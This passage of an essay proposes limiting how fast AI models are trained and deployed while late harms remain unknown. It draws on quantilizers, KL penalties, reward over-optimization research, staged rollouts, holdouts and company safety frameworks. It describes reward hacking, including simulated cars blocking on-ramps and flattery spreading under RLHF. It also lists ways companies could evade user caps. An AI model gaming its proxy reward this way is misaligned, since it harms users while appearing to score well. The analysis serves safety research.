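When researchers can find the harm without exposing the public, for example by testing software for security flaws, the company should usually test first. The only drawback is the loss of benefits during the delay, which the company can compare with the harm it might prevent. It should also set a date for a decision, because a pause provides no evidence if nobody runs the test.

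Deploying is often the better choice when a harm appears only in use but appears quickly, and the company can undo the change. One example is a new way of ranking notifications, if the main worry is that it will annoy people. The company can restore the old ranking within a day, and few users will have suffered lasting harm.

The advice app is a harder case because its harm appears only through use, and only after eighteen months. Suppose the harm affects one user in a thousand. If the company gives the new version to 3,000 people and follows them for eighteen months, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will be harmed. To recognize the harm, the company would need more people and a comparison group. But giving the app to three million people wouldn't make the harm develop sooner, so once the trial is large enough, wider use mostly exposes more people to the risk. The company could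 keep the first group small and expand once it has the evidence, unless the benefits are large enough to justify the risk of expanding sooner.

The hardest case is a harm that appears only after years of widespread use and that nobody can undo. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models hurt learning. Neither a small trial nor keeping chatbots out of every school would show what happens when every student has one and teachers redesign their courses around it. A government could instead let some districts adopt chatbots several years before others, and learn from their experience while the rest can still choose differently.

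## Limiting how far each round of training can go

A company that has decided to wait for late evidence can limit how much each round of training changes the model. AI researchers already have several methods for this, but they designed them to stop a model from exploiting flaws in a proxy. Using these methods to limit the pace of training requires an extra rule.

The forum essay *Don’t Over-Optimize Things* illustrates why less optimization can be better. An executive asks her assistant, Bob, to get her to a meeting in a nearby city as fast as possible. Bob first thinks of a taxi or a train, then a helicopter, and eventually a private jet that takes off from the street and a skydiving instructor to jump with her onto the hotel roof. The plans become worse as they get faster. Taxis and trains came to mind first because people use them often, which they do because these are usually good choices.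 Bob would have done better to choose the fastest of the ordinary options.

A system that works this way is a *mild optimizer*, which improves on a proxy only to a limited degree instead of maximizing it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this intuition into a guarantee with a design called the *quantilizer*, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It starts from a base distribution, a source of actions that people already trust, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

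The proof takes a few lines. Let p(a) be the probability that the base chooses action a, and let c(a) be a hidden cost that the proxy leaves out and that is never below zero. The quantilizer drops every action outside the best fraction and makes those inside it 1/q times as likely. No action can therefore have a probability above p(a)/q, which gives

expected cost ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × the base's expected cost

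Suppose one in 10,000 of a trusted chatbot's answers does 100 units of harm that nobody measures, so the expected harm is 0.01 units per answer. If a system picks at random from the top-rated tenth of those answers (q = 0.1), its expected harm is at most 0.1 units per answer, and reaches that only if every harmful answer is in the top tenth. If the top-rated answer is harmful, a maximizer that always gives it does 100 units of harm every time.

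The bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is. Taylor also proved that no other rule can score higher on the proxy while guaranteeing the same factor for every possible hidden cost. But the guarantee covers only one choice. If a harm depends on three choices in a row, each with q = 0.1, the factor is 1,000.

It is less clear how to build a quantilizer into a trained model. One contributor called this an open problem in the comments on a newsletter from the research organization Forethought.

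### Best-of-n, divergence penalties and early stopping

A company can get the same guarantee without training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a chatbot drafts n answers and the company shows the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can win only if it is among the drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times its usual probability. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most n times that of a single draft, as with a quantilizer at q = 1/n. But the company has to generate n answers for each one it shows.

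RLHF usually relies on a penalty instead. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from a fixed reference model, π₀:

D = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

The divergence D is measured in nats and is zero when the model and the reference are identical. Engineers train the model to maximize its average proxy score minus β × D, where a larger β keeps it closer to the reference. They can also use early stopping, which ends training before the model has moved too far from the reference.

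A KL penalty limits the average change, so it can allow a huge change in something rare. If a harmful answer goes from one in a million to one in a hundred and the other answers keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Best-of-two sampling has a divergence of up to 0.19 nats, but it can at most double the frequency of any answer.

### The over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimization against a proxy reward can move a model before the true reward stops improving. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and optimized a language model against each of these proxies.

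The proxy score kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

In these formulas, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off (this β is unrelated to the penalty strength). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so engineers could optimize against them for longer. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. The true reward depended on how far the model had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down.

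*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a proxy can fail. Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Optimization can also push the system into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to this second problem. A limit on distance addresses this problem better than the others, because it keeps the model where people have checked the proxy.

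Later research extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the greatest possible gain is roughly

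σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(pM)})

Here K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons people have made, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in the answers' true quality. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats more. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted relation between the amount of data and the best achievable gain explained about 95–99% of the variation.

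This is the closest formal support for tying a training limit to evidence. But the formula's permitted divergence grows with the number of comparisons, on the assumption that they reflect what people really want, so early ratings that miss a late harm would still increase it. The 2022 experiment doesn't cover late harm either, because the researchers could look up the true reward immediately.

### When a small divergence is not safe

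Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different way of measuring distance. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r in the situations a base model produces. Average speed, for example, is a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving. When they trained simulated self-driving cars to maximize it, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster, and drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

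They proved that, with both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π₀ over the new model's behaviour, minus 1. It increases much more than KL when something rare becomes common. In the example where the harmful answer became 10,000 times as frequent, χ² is about 100.

For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. With q = 0.5, the proxy gain is 0.80 and the penalty term is 0.60, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. With q = 0.1, the proxy gain is 1.75 but the penalty term is 1.80, so the formula no longer guarantees improvement. A company has to know r to use this result, and for late harm it can estimate r only from a model whose late effects it has already seen.

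Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations a system brings about, as well as its individual actions. In a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. A controller that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base controller in its actions, but the patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in actions left the true reward at about −73,000, the same as the base controller's. Penalizing changes in situations raised the true reward to −48,000, close to the −43,000 of a controller trained on the true reward.

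*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a further problem, which arises when errors in the proxy are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². If a model learns to produce an answer with an error of a million once in 100,000 times, its average proxy score rises by 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015 nats, and its answers are no better than before. A KL penalty can't prevent this unless it is strong enough to stop nearly all learning.

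When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty works, and loosening it leads to better answers. Kwa and colleagues found that the two open reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Future rewards could also have heavier tails. Engineers can remove the extreme case by capping the reward.

### Small steps add up

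All of these methods limit how much optimization happens in one round, but not how fast it happens overall, because engineers can start another round as soon as the last one ends. If each round uses the latest model as its base, the limits multiply. With q = 0.5, one round can double the frequency of a harmful answer, and ten rounds can multiply it by 1,024. The model reaches that limit if the proxy stays the same and the harmful answers score highest, since taking the best half ten times is the same as taking the best 1/1,024 once.

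The company behind the advice app makes twelve updates before it has any late evidence about version 1. With q = 0.5 for each update, the twelve together could multiply a rare harm by 4,096.

KL limits also accumulate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that if engineers reset the reference to the latest model after each round, and each round fully solves its own penalized problem, then after t rounds

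probability of an answer ∝ base probability × e^(t × η × reward)

where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with a penalty a tenth as strong. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the divergence from the base grows with the square of the number of rounds. Ten rounds of 0.1 nats each leave the model 10 nats from the base, about as far as picking the best of 60,000 drafts. An engineer who added up the ten rounds would think it had moved 1 nat.

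Resetting the reference lets engineers use a strong penalty in each round and still reach the highest reward. Huang and colleagues prove that if the reference stays fixed, a common training method can make the best answers extremely rare even while the average reward rises, after which learning almost stops. Reaching the highest reward is desirable if the reward measures what people want, but if it is a proxy that omits a late harm, resets lead training to the proxy's maximum.

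Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, collecting new simulated preferences each time. Restarting every round from the original model was the most reliable, though it limited how much the model could gain. When they continued from the latest model instead, it over-optimized in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. New preferences generally helped because they gave the reward model data on the behaviour that training had just produced, but they would not yet reflect harms that appear late.

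Some recent training recipes let the model move further from its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the KL penalty slows training, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks that a fixed rule can score. They propose steering training away from sharp peaks, where a tiny change in an answer greatly changes its score. This did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, but it doesn't limit how far the model moves.

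When engineers do use a reference model, they reset it for reasons unrelated to late harm. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets it when progress stalls or the divergence suddenly rises. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in training, warns that resetting weakens the link to the original model, and recommends keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. None of these recipes uses evidence that arrives late to decide when the reference may move, though a laboratory may have such a rule and not have published it.

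### A budget that late evidence renews

These results suggest a rule that none of the papers proposes. A company could measure every new model's total departure from an *anchor*, the most recent model whose late evidence has arrived and is acceptable. It would set a maximum departure and stop making changes at that limit until late evidence allowed it to move the anchor to a newer model.

Suppose the company lets no answer become more than eight times as likely as under the anchor, each update at most doubles any answer's frequency, and late evidence takes 78 weeks:

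| Week | What happens | Anchor | Maximum factor for the newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Releases version 1 | Version 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Releases version 2 | Version 0 | 4 |
| 12 | Releases version 3, then stops | Version 0 | 8 |
| 78 | Evidence on version 1 is acceptable; releases version 4 | Version 1 | 8 |
| 84 | Evidence on version 2 is acceptable; releases version 5 | Version 2 | 8 |

In the long run, the company makes three such updates every 78 weeks instead of thirteen. The speed of training is the permitted departure from the anchor divided by the lag, as in the speed condition of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If the evidence arrives late, the anchor stays in place and training slows without anyone revising a forecast.

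The rule also stops the factors from multiplying indefinitely. If the company accepts an anchor only when its measured harm per answer is at most h, every released version has an expected harm of at most 8h, however many rounds of training came before it. A fixed reference would give the same protection, but the company would eventually have to stop improving the model.

If the evidence on version 1 is bad, the company should go back to version 0 and train again with a corrected proxy. Continuing from the latest version would be riskier, because over-optimized models recovered poorly in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. The company also needs to keep some users on version 1 for the full 78 weeks.

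A company can easily enforce a factor of eight by using best-of-eight sampling from the anchor. Enforcing it on a trained model is harder, because engineers usually estimate divergence from a sample of prompts and can miss a rare answer that has become much more common. They should at least compare the new model directly with the anchor, and use χ² as well as KL.

### Where the budget falls short

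The guarantee depends on how rarely the anchor does late harm. If one in ten of the anchor's answers already does, a factor of eight allows up to eight in ten after training. A company's oldest well-studied model may itself have been trained with RLHF on immediate ratings, so the company needs to check the first anchor for late harm before relying on it.

Bad habits that are already common need very little optimization to spread to most answers. Suppose 30% of the anchor's answers flatter the user, and raters always prefer flattery. Best-of-two sampling raises the share to 51%, and best-of-eight raises it to 94%. The budget is therefore much better at keeping a rare harm rare than at stopping a mild, familiar one from spreading. A company that already suspects flattery should measure it directly and limit it separately.

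Many slow harms also depend on months of conversation. A factor of eight per answer allows a factor of about a billion over ten answers, so the formal guarantee soon becomes useless for these harms. As in the insulin example, each answer could be only slightly more agreeable while the user's life ended up very different. To cover such harms, the company would have to compare whole histories of use under the anchor and the new model. Those histories are much harder to sample, and simulated users may not change as real ones do.

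This limit keeps rare abilities rare, as well as rare harms. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If the anchor solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a limit of a factor of eight means the trained model can solve it at a rate of at most eight in 10,000.

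A company could reduce this drawback by dividing tasks as *Position* proposes and applying the budget to personal advice but not to tasks such as coding. It would still need to measure how much the model's advice has changed after each round of coding training, because training on one task can change behaviour on another.

### Impact penalties and shorter horizons

An *impact penalty* discourages a system from changing things that aren't part of its goal. In a version that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, the penalty depends on how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. If a robot pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out, it loses the ability to put the box anywhere else, so the penalty applies even if nobody thought to mention the box.

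A penalty on impact could catch a small change in behaviour that has a large effect, which a divergence penalty might miss. But the system has to predict its effects to penalize them. It can predict that a box will get stuck, but the company doesn't yet know how a chatbot will affect someone's friendships after eighteen months. Useful advice also has an impact, so a chatbot that avoided changing anything in people's lives could not help someone leave a bad job.

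Another approach shortens the period over which a system learns to plan. A chatbot trained on its total ratings over many conversations could learn to make users dependent now to get higher ratings later. *MONA* (2025) proposes training each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how much that action improves future prospects. The system then gains nothing in training from a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand or approve of.

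*MONA* shortens the system's horizon but relies on the overseer to consider the long term, so it is compatible with Denton and colleagues' argument that developers already focus too much on immediate preferences. It can prevent a system from discovering a harmful multi-step strategy, but it gives little protection when a single answer is pleasant now and harmful later, because the overseer may approve of that answer too. It also does not limit how many rounds of training take place before late evidence shows that the overseer was wrong.

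## Limiting how fast a system is deployed

A model that has barely changed in training can still do widespread harm if it reaches everyone before anyone knows its delayed effects. A company can prevent this by adding users only as fast as results from earlier users arrive. Drug companies expand their trials in phases for the same reason.

### The procedure

The company should settle its plan before the launch, when it has no sales figures to argue over:

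1. List the late harms that there is reason to suspect, and estimate the detection lag for each.
2. Pick out the harms that are serious and plausible enough to guard against. The longest lag among them sets the pace.
3. Give the new version to a first cohort, chosen at random from the people it is meant for.
4. Keep a holdout, a similar random group that stays on the old version.
5. Write down what to measure, when to measure it, and which results will stop the rollout.
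6. Expand only after the whole cohort has used the new version for the full lag.
7. Keep the old version running, so that people can go back to it.

The fifth step matters because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the company tests for a difference ten times during the trial, each time at the usual 5% level, a harmless version has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. The company can lower that chance by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. It should be able to stop the trial at any check but expand deployment only at the last one, since a good result in month three is weak evidence of a good result in month twelve.

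Reversing a deployment may take more than restoring the old software. Gans suggests that making AI adoption more reversible might require changes to institutions and infrastructure. For instance, a firm that uses a chatbot for customer service could keep some staff who still do the work themselves.

### How many people to start with

Suppose a harm never happens without the product and affects a fraction p of its users. The chance that n users all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n × p ≈ 3, so if nobody in a group of n has been harmed, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

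To rule out a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 people and must follow them for the whole lag, since adding people doesn't make a harm appear sooner. If a fifth of the cohort will probably drop out, the company should start with 37,500 and try hard to reach the dropouts, who may have left because of the harm. A single case among 30,000 people raises the upper limit on the harm's rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

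The rule works for something as distinctive as the rare cancer that DES caused. It doesn't work for a common condition that the product makes slightly worse, because many cases would occur without the product. Suppose 10% of people become seriously lonely in a given year, and a new chatbot raises this to 10.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company needs about 58,000 people on the new version and 58,000 on the old one. If the chatbot adds only 1 case per 10,000 people, the company needs about 141 million in each group, so the increase would be practically undetectable. Ruling out a new disease at that rate takes only 30,000 people.

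### A six-year schedule

Suppose the lag is 12 months, the first cohort has 30,000 people, and the company quadruples the number of users each time a full year passes without a case.

| Years since launch | Users after expansion | People followed for a full year | Upper limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 | Unknown |
| 1 | 120,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 480,000 | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
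| 3 | 1.9 million | 480,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 4 | 7.7 million | 1.9 million | 1 in 640,000 |
| 5 | 31 million | 7.7 million | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 6 | 123 million | 31 million | 1 in 10 million |

Each expansion adds three new users for every existing one. If none of the n existing users has been harmed, the expected number of cases among the 3n new ones is at most about 3n × 3/n = 9, whatever the size of n. If the company expanded tenfold each time, it would reach 300 million people after four years, and the limit would be 27 cases per step. If it expanded from 30,000 people to 123 million in one step after the first year, the limit would be about 12,300.

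The first cohort also gives warning of harms that appear more slowly than the one the company planned for. By year five, 30,000 people have used the product for five years, while most users have had it for less than a year.

In practice, no company will check on 31 million people individually. If a company follows a random sample of 120,000, the upper limit stays at 1 in 40,000 from then on, and the later steps are useful mainly for catching harms that depend on how many people use the product. A company that doesn't suspect such harms could reasonably speed up after year two.

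Starting with 480,000 people would save two years, but a harm that affects one user in ten would reach 48,000 people instead of 3,000 before anyone knew about it. With an eighteen-month lag like the advice app's, the six expansions in the table would take nine years. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A product on the twelve-month schedule would need eight years to reach that many.

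### Releasing quickly and keeping a holdout

The company could instead give the new version to 99% of its 123 million users at once and keep 1% on the old one. If it can measure loneliness in everyone, the smallest rise it could detect after a year would be from 10% to about 10.08%. With 30,000 people in each group, the smallest detectable rise would be to about 10.7%. People would also get about 730 million user-years of use from the new version over the six years, compared with 41 million under the schedule.

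By releasing a change quickly with a holdout, the company loses the protection of a staged schedule if the change turns out to be harmful. A harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 would reach about 12,000 people in the first year, compared with about three people in the first cohort of a staged release. A quick release with a holdout therefore suits changes that are probably safe and easy to undo, while the staged schedule is better for changes that could do lasting damage.

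A company can learn from a holdout only about the outcomes it measures. Facebook keeps its ad-free group to measure the combined effect of many experiments, and the people in the group don't know they are in it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed more than 53,000 people but still could not reliably detect a difference smaller than $3.18 a month, or about 10%, in how much people valued Facebook.

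People in a chatbot holdout can get the new version through a friend or a second account. If 30% of them do, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the company needs about twice as many people to detect it. Some effects also reach people who never switch versions, such as pupils whose teacher redesigns a course around chatbots.

For such effects, the company could assign whole schools or towns, but this requires many more people, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation between schoolmates of only 0.02, a study needs about eleven times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually. Some effects, such as a change in what employers expect of everyone, would still spread between schools and towns.

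Holdouts also raise an ethical problem, since the new version may be better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how, in 2025, the company worked with mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Withholding these changes from a random group for a year would be hard to justify. The company could give urgent safety fixes to everybody and hold back only the changes whose long-term effects are in doubt. This tradeoff is worthwhile, even though it makes the comparison less clean.

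If the new version looks harmful halfway through, stopping at once may leave the evidence too weak to convince anyone, while continuing exposes people to a harm the company already suspects. An outside board with access to the results should decide whether to stop, as one did in the rofecoxib trial. People in the first cohort should also give informed consent, even though this makes the cohort less typical of all users. Running an experiment without consent is much easier to defend when it removes people's ads than when it tests whether a chatbot damages their friendships.

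### When the model changes before the study ends

AI companies replace models much faster than researchers can finish a one-year study. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model dated seven weeks apart, 15 August and 3 October 2025. A one-year study of the August version would still have been running when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026. GPT-5.6 came in three variants (Moon, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, 2026), and each would need its own follow-up study.

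A company could keep a small group of users on each version. If it released a version every six weeks and followed each group for 78 weeks, it would have thirteen old versions running at once. Thirteen groups of 60,000 people would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so finding enough people would be easy. The main difficulties would be running and securing thirteen old models, and persuading people to stay on them while everyone else got something better.

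Holding one feature constant may be more practical than holding a whole model constant. Facebook's ad-free group lasted nine years because its members received other updates and went without only the ads. A chatbot company could assign some users to a less flattering or less intimate style and keep that difference through every new model. It would then learn about the effects of the style, which may last for years even though no single model does. This method would miss a harm that came from one particular version.

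Limits on users also need to cover changes in how a model is offered. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* lists a new sales channel for the enterprise version of ChatGPT on 9 November 2026 and a new ChatGPT feature for businesses on 10 November. Either could change who uses a model and what they use it for, without any new training.

### How AI companies stage releases now

AI companies already limit some releases, but mainly to prevent fast, visible misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software infrastructure. It later widened access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for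 general use. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 and send risky ones about hacking or biology to a weaker model.

Anthropic expanded access when it judged these safeguards strong enough. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour and had not found one. Staging access this way is sensible for misuse, because a tester can learn within hours whether an attack works. But two months was too short to show whether using the model for a year makes people lonelier or less skilled.

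Anthropic requires that even business customers' traffic on these models be kept for 30 days, to help it catch complex attacks, and promises to delete the data afterwards in almost all cases. Deleting the data protects privacy, but anyone investigating a harm that takes eighteen months to appear would need volunteers who had agreed to have their records kept longer.

OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first, at the request of the US government and again over security concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

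In August 2026 OpenAI went further and slowed training itself. It had found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and it was also responding to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

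OpenAI holds back the next large step until it has evidence from smaller ones, but that evidence arrives quickly. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding suspicious activity, and if staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. A company willing to commit that much computing power to monitoring could probably maintain a long-term holdout too.

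OpenAI monitors some risks to wellbeing, including emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In its published tests, another language model checks whether ChatGPT's answers break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment. Such tests can run before every release, so they are useful as early warnings. But the answers are only a surrogate for what happens to people, and OpenAI would have to follow users to find out whether better scores lead to less dependence.

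### What safety frameworks require

The companies' formal safety policies concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if the harm is also "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm could qualify if nobody could remedy it, but the three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and handles it through other policies.

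Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is likewise limited to catastrophic risks, and Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects. The policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a company promised to wait eighteen months, it could easily rewrite that promise before the time was up.

The law pushes companies a little further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Gradual harm, such as thousands of people each losing a skill or a friendship over two years, would not count as a single incident. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to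 sway elections, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects to rely largely on monitoring after release.

The European code gives developers more scope to consider slow harms. A sample policy from the evaluation group METR, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), includes public health among the risks that a developer should review. The developer would use data from monitoring and incident reports, and reassess its framework at least once a year. A yearly review could take account of slow harms if someone had collected the evidence. None of these policies appears to make the number of new users depend on how long the company has followed earlier users.

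### Rivals and enforcement

A company that delays deployment may lose customers to its competitors. Anthropic gives this as a reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest safety standards even if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing protection.

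The argument is weaker for slow harms to individual users than for catastrophes. One reckless developer could cause a disaster that affects everyone, however careful the others are. But if a chatbot gradually makes its users dependent, a company that limits its rollout protects the people it keeps off the product, unless they use a similar one instead. If four in five of them choose an equally harmful rival, the limit prevents only a fifth of the harm it otherwise would, but the company still loses most of the business, which few companies will accept for long.

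OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. As a compromise, a company could adopt a similar rule for speed, allowing it to expand faster to match a competitor only if it says so and keeps its holdout.

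A limit shared by all the leading developers would be more reliable. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge the safety arguments of all these developers, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls for regulation that applies to them equally. Independent auditors could start judging these arguments under voluntary agreements, but only a government could compel a company that refused.

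A government can quickly halt a model that runs on a company's own servers. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a new safeguard. An emergency order can thus affect more people than it targets, which is a reason to agree on user limits and stopping rules before a launch.

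A regulator would have to look for evasion, because a company can obey a limit on paper while exposing more people:

- It could stay under a cap on accounts by reaching people through other firms' apps, or by getting each person to use the product for longer. Total hours of use and computing costs would then rise faster than the reported number of users.
- It could present a new model as a minor update. An auditor could send the same few thousand questions from ordinary accounts every week and investigate if the answers changed suddenly without an announced release.
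- It could quietly drop people with bad results from the study. An auditor who held the original random list could check how many people were missing from each group.

### Models that nobody can recall

Every step of the procedure depends on the developer controlling access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy and run the model. The developer can't cap the number of users, keep a reliable holdout group or withdraw the model if a harm appears in month eighteen.

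Publishing a model has benefits that partly offset this. People can inspect and adapt the model, keep their data private, and go on using a version they like. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing a model that could help both attackers and defenders. Withholding it delays only people who have no adequate substitute. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restricting access can leave defenders worse off.

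A compromise is to give the system to selected defenders first and publish it later. This helps only if they finish building their protection before attackers find a substitute. If building it takes two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year delay has an 11% chance of working. Commey's model covers misuse, but a similar condition applies to slow harm, where a delay before publication is useful only if somebody completes a study during it.

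A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could first run the model on its own servers and follow a cohort of users for as long as late harms may take to appear. The case for waiting is weaker if similar weights are already available, since many people will use those instead. It is strongest for the first model with some new feature, such as a companion designed for children, because the developer could still withhold the weights if the results were bad.
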